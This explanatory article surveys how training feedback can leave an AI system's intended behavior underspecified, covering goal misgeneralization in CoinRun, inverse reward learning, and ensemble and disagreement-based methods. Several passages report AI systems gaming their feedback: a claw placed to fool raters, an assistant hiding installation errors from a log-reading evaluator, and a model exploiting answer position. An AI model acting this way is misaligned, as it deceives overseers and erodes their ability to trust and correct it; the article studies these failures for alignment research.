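# Can an overseer know when its feedback is insufficient to specify the intended behavior?

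## What it means for feedback to leave behavior unspecified

Developers of AI systems seldom write out what a system should do in every situation. Instead, they train a model by showing it examples or scoring its attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the examples or earn high scores. These examples and scores are feedback, and the person, team or other AI system that supplies them is the overseer. Feedback covers a limited set of situations. Outside that set, two models that satisfied the overseer equally well may act very differently. An overseer would like to know during training, while everything the model does looks right, whether its feedback leaves room for such differences. Researchers disagree about whether that is possible.

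Feedback takes several forms, including demonstrations, preference labels, numerical scores, and written rules. A demonstration is an example of the intended behavior, such as a person guiding a robot arm through a task or writing the answer a chatbot should give. A preference label records which of two outputs the overseer thinks is better. Preference labels suit tasks where people can recognize a good result but can't write down what makes it good.

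*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers of language models combine these materials in three steps. First they train the model to answer questions rather than just continue a text. Then they collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict from those labels which answers people will prefer. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Lambert calls the reward model's signal "at best a proxy objective". No person has to read most of the answers in this step, so the language model's behavior depends heavily on what the reward model learned from the labels.

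### The coin at the end of the level

The standard small example is CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so developers can have as many different ones as they like.

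Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents (models that act in an environment) on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agents still dodged enemies, cleared obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on the way. To test whether the agents had learned to seek the end wall rather than to move right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent ran straight through it.

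The success rates in this experiment can mislead because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In a later study of the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before.

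The feedback was correct. The game's reward, R, gives 10 for touching the coin, and an imaginary reward, R′, gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. R and R′ are identical on the training levels, so even a hundred thousand such levels can't distinguish them. A small number of levels where they differ helps far more. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in a level.

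Feedback is underspecified when several goals or models fit it equally well but lead to different behavior elsewhere. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, one in which two goals that fit the feedback lead to different actions. When a model competently pursues the unintended goal in such a situation, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the underlying condition, which it calls "goal-environment ambiguity", and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may result in goal misgeneralization.

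Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model when its behavior in some setting amounts to performing a task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires anything. By this standard, the CoinRun agent had two goals in training but only one after the coin was moved.

The same thing happens to language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training example was factually and logically correct, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

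### Misspecification, noise and lack of skill

Models also go wrong for other reasons, which need different remedies. Under misspecification, the feedback itself rewards something the overseer does not want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that human raters were training to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the raters approved. Langosco and colleagues distinguish such cases from the coin example by checking whether the bad behavior would earn a high training reward. The claw's behavior did, because it fooled the raters. An agent that runs past the coin would earn nothing for doing so, because the game's reward is correct even for that situation, which never came up in training.

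Noisy feedback is different from underspecified feedback. When people label the same output differently, the randomness in their labels creates what statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. If half of all labelers prefer a frank answer to a harmful question and half prefer a refusal, asking a thousand more will measure the split more precisely but won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, so more or better feedback could remove it. The uncertainty in CoinRun is purely epistemic. Its reward contains no noise but leaves the goal unspecified, so an overseer who looked only for conflicting labels would miss the problem.

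Noise in demonstrations can produce uncertainty about the goal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) treats a person demonstrating a task to a robot as careful about some features of the task and careless about others. The number βᵢ measures how much care the person takes over feature i, and θᵢ is the feature's weight in the person's true goal. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations vary so much in that feature that every value of θᵢ explains them equally well. The person may have neglected the feature because of mental strain, or because the training environment made it hard to exercise. Further demonstrations aimed at that feature can reduce the uncertainty.

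Lack of skill is easier to recognize than a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so there was no unintended goal to attribute to it. Better general training should help such an agent, but it may make matters worse when an agent has the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. If the scoring is systematically off, better predictions let the system plan more competently toward the wrong result.

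Even when an overseer can see a bad output, it can be hard to tell what caused it. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. Shah and colleagues suspected underspecification. If nearly all the training questions were innocent, "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But the developers had told labelers to put helpfulness first, so the labelers may have rewarded answers like this one, which would be misspecification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed instead that the labels on harmful questions were noisy because labelers had disagreed. Shah and colleagues left the case open. The answer is compatible with all three explanations, and only the training data could show which is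 right.

### When ambiguity costs something

Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward in a game changes no decision, so observed behavior cannot reveal the scale of the rewards, and nobody needs to know it. Langosco and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on inferring rewards from behavior, distinguish this from ambiguity between goals that call for different behavior in some situation. Even then, the difference in behavior may be too small to matter.

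In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it her past choices. The assistant assumes that she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense and night flights and strongly dislikes stops. The assistant infers weights of 1, −5 and 2, which would suit someone who enjoys expensive night flights. The first three rows below are one of the choices that Alice showed the assistant. The last two are a later choice, invented here for illustration.

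| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shown: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Shown: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Shown: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| Later: cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights rank the first flight highest among the first three, because it is the only non-stop one and the dislike of stops outweighs every other difference. As long as Alice's options look like that, the assistant's error doesn't change which flight it books. Once two non-stop flights are available, it books the expensive night flight, and she loses 7 points on her own scale.

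The loss in any situation is the value of the best action minus the value of the action that the rival goal recommends, both measured by the intended goal. How much an ambiguity matters overall depends on that loss and on how often such situations arise. An overseer therefore needs to know whether any goals that still fit the feedback would recommend different actions where a mistake would cause a large loss. It does not need to narrow them down to a single goal. For example, weights of 0.999, −5 and 2 also fit Alice's choices, but it hardly ever matters whether the assistant learned those or 1, −5 and 2.

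When feedback doesn't specify the goal, a competent agent that learns the wrong one can do more harm than an incompetent agent. The sphere-visiting agent had trained alongside a bot that knew the right order, and it had learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties it was collecting. It could usually have avoided penalties by standing still.

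### The same problem without goals

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes underspecification as a problem for machine learning in general, not only for agents. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. If those models behave differently on data from other sources, the held-out score doesn't help developers choose among them, and which one the procedure returns is more or less arbitrary.

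D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. A β of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a β of 0.7 with two both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. They plotted two forecasts that fit the same early cases identically but differed by orders of magnitude in the peak number of infections.

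They then looked for the effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with identical data and settings. Only the random seed differed, which determines chance events such as the model's starting values. On held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

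D'Amour and colleagues base their case for underspecification on the spread in performance between the copies. The fall from 76% to 20% is weaker evidence, because it occurred in all the copies. If training had produced the same flaw in every copy, they would all have failed to the same degree. They failed to different degrees because they had reached different solutions, which scored about the same on the held-out images.

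Langosco and colleagues also trained their CoinRun agents with several random seeds, but the agents consistently ran to the right. Although both sets of training data left the intended behavior unspecified, retraining with a new seed reveals this only in the image classifiers. Comparing models trained with different seeds can therefore miss underspecification.

Goal misgeneralization does not explain why every agent learned "go right" when "get the coin" was equally available. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account "does not predict in advance" which goal training will produce; it shows only that either could result. The outcome depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model's design and training algorithm to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. Shah and colleagues add that they built many of their examples to go wrong, so the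 examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in ordinary training.

Without a theory of inductive bias, intuition is an unreliable guide to how an agent will generalize. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it was following color more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger set of maze experiments, with over 100 sequences of training tasks, and found that shape tended to matter more than color. They also found that goals learned early in training could persist through a later stage. They can predict much of this behavior from an agent's training history, which is progress on the question Shah and colleagues left open, though so far only for small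 agents in toy mazes.

Researchers disagree about what an overseer can do before the coin is moved. Some hold that the overseer can calculate the ambiguity from the feedback, by giving each candidate goal a probability and seeing how probable "go right" remains after the training levels. Others train several models on the same feedback and treat disagreement among them as the sign of a gap. Where the feedback includes written rules, another proposal is to test the rules for cases that they leave open or in which they conflict. Another view is that good behavior under feedback cannot show which goal a model has learned, since a model with the wrong goal may behave just as well. In the last approach, the learner should assume that its feedback is insufficient and ask, or hold back, when the goals that still fit the feedback call for different actions.

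## The view that ambiguity can be calculated from the feedback

An overseer who can list the goals a model might learn and describe how feedback depends on the goal can calculate how much ambiguity the feedback leaves. CoinRun is an easy case. Anyone who had written down both "get the coin" and "go right" could have seen, without training an agent, that the training levels don't distinguish between them. Researchers who take this view want to do the same for tasks with too many possible goals to compare by hand.

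Their main tool is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function, the rule that scores behavior, from somebody's behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this inference needs a behavioral model, meaning an assumption about how a person's goal shapes their actions. In the simplest model, people always choose the best action. Another very common model allows for mistakes by making the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after that action and β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values of β they almost never choose an action with a much lower Q than the best one.

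The algorithm then uses the model in reverse to infer goals from behavior. A long detour around a school would be a serious mistake for a driver who cared only about speed, so it is evidence against that goal. But it doesn't show whether the driver is worried about children or about speed cameras. Several goals usually remain plausible, and the question is how many and whether the ambiguity matters.

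### What unlimited feedback cannot settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which goals would remain consistent with an infinite amount of feedback. They treated each kind of feedback as a function f that maps a reward function R to the data an overseer with that goal would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the overseer's feedback would be the same under R₁ and R₂, however much of it there was. The ambiguity of the feedback is the set of all reward functions that would produce the same data as the true one.

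They describe the use of a reward function in the same way. Let g(R) be the best policy under R, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The feedback is good enough for this use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because then every reward function that fits the feedback has the same best policy.

A lot of feedback passes this test if the model will act in the environment where the overseer gave the feedback, but it can fail when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations by an optimal demonstrator leave rewards almost unconstrained in places the demonstrator never visits. The demonstrations rule out only rewards high enough that the demonstrator would have gone there. If the model later spends its time in such places, its goal there depends mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

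Much smaller changes can have the same effect. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome A half the time and to outcome B otherwise. Demonstrations can reveal only the action's average reward, so rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B fit just as well as 0 for A and 10 for B. If the action always leads to A after deployment, its reward is now either 10 or 0, and no number of training demonstrations would show which. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's chances of leading to each outcome have changed, the reward functions that fit the demonstrations can give that action any value. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on outcomes as well as actions.

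An overseer could settle that example by using preference labels to compare A with B directly, but preference labels can also be insufficient. Developers usually assume that people compare two clips of behavior by the total reward in each, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that such preferences can fail to identify the best policy even when the overseer compares every possible pair of clips infinitely often.

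One of their examples is a gamble. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, it would average −0.5 and the safe action would be better. An overseer who always prefers the clip with the higher total would give the same labels in both cases, ranking winning above safety and safety above losing, even though the best policy is different.

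An overseer who makes mistakes reveals more here than one who makes none. If labelers err more often when two clips are close in value, their error rate shows how far apart the clips are. In the standard formula, the probability that a labeler chooses the better clip is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in partial return. A labeler following it would choose safety over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were 9. Infinite data would reveal that difference, but few real datasets are large enough, and the inference would also require real labelers' mistakes to follow the formula very closely.

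The rate of mistakes doesn't resolve the ambiguity in tasks that can end early. If an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 points to every step would make it gain by never arriving. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so every preference and error rate stays the same. Knox and colleagues also studied clips of a single step, as in the best-known uses of preference labels to train language models. They found that such labels carry no information about how much less a delayed reward is worth, although that can change the best policy.

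Knox and colleagues suggest assuming that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. They prove that preferences based on regret identify the best policy. Only optimal clips have zero regret, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal. In a delivery game on a grid, regret also predicted people's actual preferences better than partial return did. This approach assumes that people can recognize an optimal action, which is least plausible on tasks where the overseer knows less than the model.

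### Updating on the coin

These proofs concern infinite feedback. With finite feedback, an overseer can give each candidate goal a probability and update it with Bayes' rule. To get the new odds of one goal against another, the overseer multiplies the old odds by how many times likelier the feedback is under the first goal than under the second.

Suppose that "get the coin" and "go right" start at even odds, and that the demonstrator takes the better of two routes 95% of the time. When the coin is at the right-hand end, the same route is better for both goals. Every demonstration is then equally likely under both, so even a million demonstrations leave the odds at 1:1. If the overseer moves the coin somewhere else and the demonstrator goes to it, that choice has a probability of 95% under "get the coin" and 5% under "go right", a ratio of 19. Two such demonstrations make the odds 19 × 19,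 or 361:1, in favor of "get the coin".

The overseer also wants to know how bad a mistake could be. Suppose the agent pursues the coin, and its regret would be 0.8 if the real goal were "go right", where 0 is the best possible performance and 1 is no better than acting at random. The 95% value at risk is the smallest value such that regret has at least a 95% probability of being at or below it.

| Demonstrations so far | Odds of "get the coin" to "go right" | Probability of "go right" | 95% value at risk |
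|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| A million, coin at the right | 1:1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| The same, plus one with the coin elsewhere | 19:1 | 5% | 0, with no margin |
| The same, plus two with the coin elsewhere | 361:1 | 0.3% | 0 |

The bound drops all at once with only two candidates, but would fall gradually with many. Either way, an overseer who calculated it after a million ordinary levels would get 0.8 and know that the feedback was insufficient. This is the best case for the view because the overseer learns of the problem before anything goes wrong, and also learns what kind of level would help.

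The regret of 0.8 in the last column, though, is an average over levels with the coin in various places. On ordinary levels the agent loses nothing whichever goal is right, so an overseer who computed regret on those levels alone would get a bound of 0 from the start. To get the warning, the overseer must already have thought of levels where the coin moves.

### A stopping rule for demonstrations

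*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) turns this kind of calculation into a test that a robot can run on itself. The robot assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of ground it is on, and that the person chooses actions by the e^(βQ) rule. It can't list the infinitely many possible sets of weights, so it uses a sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw them in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations.

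The robot plans to act on the single most probable set of weights. For every sampled set, it asks how badly that plan would do if those weights were the true ones. It measures this by the normalized expected value difference:

(V* − V_robot) / (V* − V_random)

V* is the value of the best policy under the sampled weights, V_robot is the value of the robot's policy, and V_random is the value of choosing actions at random. The scale of a reward function is arbitrary, so a raw loss of 7 points means little by itself. Dividing the loss by the gap between V* and V_random removes the effect of scale. A result of 0.1 means that the robot loses a tenth of that gap.

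The robot then sorts the results and finds the 95% value at risk. A small sample might make this figure too low by chance, so Trinh and colleagues use a higher result from the list. With 100 samples, they take roughly the 98th lowest instead of the 95th. If that number is no higher than a threshold the person has chosen, the robot declares the demonstrations sufficient. Otherwise it asks for another.

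In a simple 5×5 grid, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Older mathematical guarantees require far more, and one would need about 1.6 million demonstrations to bound the same measure at 0.1 in grid worlds. Trinh and colleagues also compared their rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments, including a driving task and a moon landing. One stops when the robot's policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations. It made many more wrong calls, because a policy can stop changing without having been shown to be right, as it would after a thousand similar levels in the coin example. The other holds back some demonstrations and stops when the robot's policy matches them. It was about as accurate as the new rule but needed more demonstrations.

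The worst error for an overseer is a robot that declares itself ready when it isn't. This happened less than 5% of the time until around a fifth of the demonstrations contained mistakes. Trinh and colleagues also let the robot request its next demonstration at the state with the highest value at risk, which cut the number of demonstrations by about 13%. In CoinRun, the same rule would select a level with the coin out of place, provided such levels were among the options.

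Eleven people then taught robots in the grid and driving tasks without knowing which stopping rule was in use. With the new test, they had to demonstrate an action in 22% of the grid's states, compared with 45% and 64% with the simpler rules. In the driving task, the new test required 25%, compared with 69% and 60%. Participants also gave higher average ratings to the policies learned with the new test, but the differences were not statistically significant.

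These results are good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence that it works when part of the task is systematically missing from the feedback, as with a coin that never moves. In the simulations, Trinh and colleagues drew the demonstrated states at random from the same environment in which they measured regret, so the feedback had no such gap.

### Features that vary and features that never do

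*Robots That Know What to Ask*, the 2026 study of demonstrators who attend to some features and neglect others, uses variation between demonstrations as a simple proxy for ambiguity. Someone who is taking care to keep a coffee cup upright will do so every time. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies widely, either the person doesn't care about that distance or they had no attention to spare for it. The robot treats the wide variation as a sign of underspecification and asks the person about that feature.

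To decide what counts as wide, the researchers simulated demonstrators who cared about different combinations of features and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator was and wasn't attending to it. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records and picks the most probable set of neglected features. Since features that nobody cares about also vary, a language model first removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. If the language model removes a feature that matters, the robot will never ask about it.

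After finding a neglected feature, such as the distance to the laptop, the robot says it is unsure how to handle it and requests more demonstrations. It then treats the new demonstrations as informative about the laptop and the old ones as informative about everything else. In simulation, this recovered the person's goal faster than asking about features at random, and performed nearly as well as a version that was always told which feature the demonstrator had neglected.

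The researchers also tested the questions with twelve people guiding a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after a specific question improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a normalized scale, while demonstrations given without guidance or after watching the robot's own attempt made it slightly worse. The improvement depended largely on the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations that followed a question also made the reward worse, and when the researchers applied it to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer significant. The questions did not significantly reduce people's workload, and equal numbers of participants preferred the question and watching the robot's attempt. In this part of the study, the researchers chose the feature the robot asked about, so it was always the right one. The evidence that the robot can find the right feature by itself therefore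 comes from simulated demonstrators, who ignored that feature completely.

In CoinRun, the hard part is detecting the ambiguity. In every successful demonstration on the training levels, the character finishes at both the coin and the right-hand end. Its final distance from each doesn't vary, so the variance test would class both features as well specified. A person who had never thought about the right-hand end would appear to have aimed for it every time. *Robots That Know What to Ask* acknowledges in its introduction that some features may "remain constant" during training and that people then can't show how to handle them, but a test based on variation will miss those features.

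The full Bayesian calculation avoids this mistake because it accounts for what the demonstrator would have done under the other goal. On the training levels, the demonstrator would have acted the same way under either goal, so the odds stay even. Variation in a feature across the demonstrations is a useful sign that the demonstrator ignored it, but a lack of variation is little evidence that the demonstrator cared about it until the overseer has checked that the environment allowed the feature to vary.

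### A missing goal or a wrong model of the overseer

The main objection to all these methods is that they assume the true goal is among the candidates and the behavioral model is right. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidate goals, so if the true goal isn't one of them, a wrong goal may end up looking certain.

Suppose the overseer had overlooked a third goal, "touch yellow things". The coin is the only yellow thing in the levels, so both demonstrations with a moved coin fit this goal as well as they fit "get the coin". If all three goals had been equally probable at the start, the odds after those demonstrations would be 361:361:1, and "get the coin" would have a probability of just under 50%. Without the third goal, the overseer would have calculated 99.7% from the same feedback, and the calculation would not have revealed the omission. Trinh and colleagues' robot considers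 infinitely many sets of weights, but it has the same weakness, because every set uses the features that somebody gave the robot.

A wrong behavioral model makes the likelihoods wrong. The factor of 19 came from assuming that the demonstrator takes the better route 95% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, each demonstration is only 1.5 times likelier under "get the coin" than under "go right". Two demonstrations then give odds of 2.25:1, which leaves "go right" with a probability of 31%. The same demonstrations can therefore justify different levels of confidence, depending on a rate that the overseer has to get from some other source.

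Skalse and Abate think that no behavioral model will ever be free of such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. The usual models, for instance, assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate and ignore risk, and people do neither. Learning the behavioral model from the same data as the goal doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate explanations are always available to a learner that prefers simple ones. Such a learner might conclude that a person wants the opposite of what they actually want and is consistently terrible at getting it.

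How bad this is depends on whether a small error in the behavioral model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. If so, overseers can use a roughly correct model and keep improving it. Skalse and Abate describe an empirical study that offers some support for this. It found that wrong behavioral models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

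### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

The standard models assume that people see everything they are judging. Errors caused by missing information will become more common as AI systems do longer and more complicated work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who don't see everything. It assumes that an evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened, then prefers whichever of two cases has the higher expected return, where the return is the total reward for everything that took place. It then examines what someone who knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly could learn from infinitely many such comparisons.

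Sometimes the feedback is not enough to specify the intended behavior. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. Suppose that both cases have a true value of 11 and that the evaluator thinks them equally probable. Values of 1 for the installation without the instruction and 21 for the one with it have the same average, so they would produce the same feedback. An assistant trained on those values could learn to hide its errors, and more comparisons of the same kind would not prevent this.

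Lang and colleagues give a general formula for the remaining ambiguity. Let G list the true return of everything that could happen, and let B be a table of the evaluator's beliefs, so that B·G gives the expected return of each observation. If a list G′ satisfies B·G′ = 0, adding it to G changes no expected return and therefore no feedback. The ambiguity consists of every such G′ that some reward function could produce.

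That last condition can remove the ambiguity altogether, even when the evaluator cannot tell two events apart. In a second example, the assistant may install a software package silently or skip the installation, and the log looks the same in both cases. The feedback still determines the returns. A return is the sum of the rewards for each stage, and the evaluator sees most of these stages in other, unambiguous logs. Those logs determine the value of skipping the installation. The value of installing silently is then the only unknown, and it can be calculated from the average for the ambiguous log.

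In simulations of these two examples, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs. Ordinary training produced the wrong behavior in all four settings they report, and the adapted version produced the best behavior in three. In one of those three, some ambiguity remained according to their theory, and they attributed the success to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns, so an approximately correct model of the evaluator can be good enough for this kind of feedback.

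This is still a lot to ask, since nobody holds a probability for every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a more realistic description in which people judge a piece of work by a few features they believe it has. In one example, an evaluator scores blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator overlooks a vulnerability in one block and sees none in the others. The scores therefore contain no information about how much vulnerabilities matter, and a reward function that favors vulnerabilities fits the scores perfectly.

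Lang and Forré fix this by adding a block that looks to the evaluator just like the misjudged one, except that it has an obvious vulnerability. The difference between the two scores is the weight the evaluator gives to vulnerabilities. The evaluator still misjudges the original block, but anyone with a correct model of what the evaluator believed about each block can now work out the correct reward.

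Lang and Forré also have a partial answer to the objection that nobody knows what evaluators believe. Instead of the exact model, an overseer could use a broader one that covers it, meaning it can represent every combination of goals and feedback that the exact model can. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity under the broader model, the inferred reward is correct, even though the overseer never learns which of the beliefs allowed by the model are the evaluator's. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one, and an overseer would usually need more varied feedback to remove it. Similarly, adding "touch yellow things" to the list of goals in CoinRun made the list safer but made the feedback insufficient. Lang and Forré suggest building a broad enough model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model. They have not yet tested whether such a model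 would cover the beliefs of a real evaluator.

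## The view that disagreement between models exposes the gaps

To calculate how much ambiguity the feedback leaves, an overseer needs a list of the goals a model might learn, or at least of the features those goals could depend on. Some researchers let training produce the candidate goals instead. They train a group of models, called an ensemble, on the same feedback and look for new inputs on which the models' answers differ. Each such input may be a distinguishing situation, and the overseer can find it without being able to describe any of the goals involved.

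Disagreement between models is most useful when people judge by many standards at once. As *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, a preference label doesn't record which qualities made one answer better than the other. A labeler may have chosen an answer because it was accurate, polite or long, and a reward model could learn any mixture of these. Nobody could list all the mixtures, but if one reward model scores a long wrong answer highest and another scores a short correct one highest, the overseer knows that the labels haven't settled how much length matters.

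### Asking where a committee splits

In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, a method that uses disagreement between models to choose questions for a teacher. The hypotheses consistent with the examples the teacher has labeled so far form the version space. The most informative yes-or-no question splits this space in half, because either answer then eliminates half of it. For most kinds of model, nobody can measure the version space directly, since training returns only one hypothesis at a time. Seung and colleagues therefore draw several hypotheses from it at random to form a committee. The learner asks the teacher about an input on which the committee splits evenly, adds the answer to the training data, and draws a new committee.

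Their simplest example is a guessing game. The teacher picks a number between 0 and 1 and says whether each guess is too high or too low. The version space is the interval that the replies haven't ruled out. Random guesses soon tend to fall outside this interval, where the reply is already known. After twenty random guesses, the interval still covers 9% of the original range on average. A large committee splits evenly near the middle of the interval, so a guess at that point roughly halves it, and twenty such guesses reduce it to about a millionth of the original range.

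*Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proves that a committee of two is enough for the error to fall exponentially with the number of questions, as long as the information gained from each question stays above some minimum.

In the 1992 analysis, the true rule is always in the version space and the teacher never makes a mistake. Even then, disagreements become harder to find as the committee improves. If the learner waits for random inputs to produce a disagreement, the wait grows in inverse proportion to the remaining error. An overseer looking for a rare distinguishing situation would have the same difficulty.

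### Choosing comparisons for people

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used disagreement among three reward models to choose which video clips people should compare. Each clip showed one or two seconds of an agent controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game. They trained each reward model on a different random resample of the human preference labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

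Christiano and colleagues compared this method with choosing pairs at random, using simulated labels based on each task's true reward. The results were mixed, and in some tasks choosing by disagreement made the agent perform worse. They call their method a crude approximation and say that the ideal would be to choose questions by the expected value of the answer. Disagreement doesn't measure that value, because three reward models may differ most over clips that are irrelevant to what the agent should do, just as two sets of weights can differ widely and still lead to the same flight for Alice.

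The choice of clips also limits what a committee can reveal. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over. Early clips come from an agent that can barely play, so they may not include the situations where the reward model is wrong.

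### Training models to differ

An ordinary ensemble is a set of models of the same kind, trained with different random seeds. Such an ensemble exposed the underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers but not in CoinRun, where every agent ran to the right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) argues that neural networks tend to settle on the simplest features that fit the data, and that every member of an ordinary ensemble shares this tendency.

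A classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand could fit the training data perfectly by recognizing either the animal or the background. If the background is easier to learn, ten retrained classifiers may all rely on it and agree that a cow in the desert is a camel.

Their method, DivDis, trains models to disagree. Besides the labeled pictures, it needs unlabeled ones from the setting where the overseer will use the classifier. A single network processes each picture and passes the result to several small output layers, called heads, which each give their own answer. Training minimizes the sum

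Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head i. The first term is each head's error on the labeled pictures, so every head has to fit the feedback. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabeled pictures, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. The third is optional and discourages degenerate solutions, such as a head that calls every unlabeled picture a cow. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

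Mutual information works better here than a count of disagreements. Suppose the unlabeled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Two heads that both recognize the animal always agree, and their mutual information is one bit. If one of them is reversed to always give the opposite answer, they never agree, but their mutual information is still one bit because both answers depend on the animal. A head that recognizes the animal and one that recognizes the background agree on half of the pictures, and knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. Their mutual information is zero, so training favors this pair.

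Next, DivDis ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads differ on them, and a person labels the top few. DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of these right. In the example, one label for a cow in the desert would be enough.

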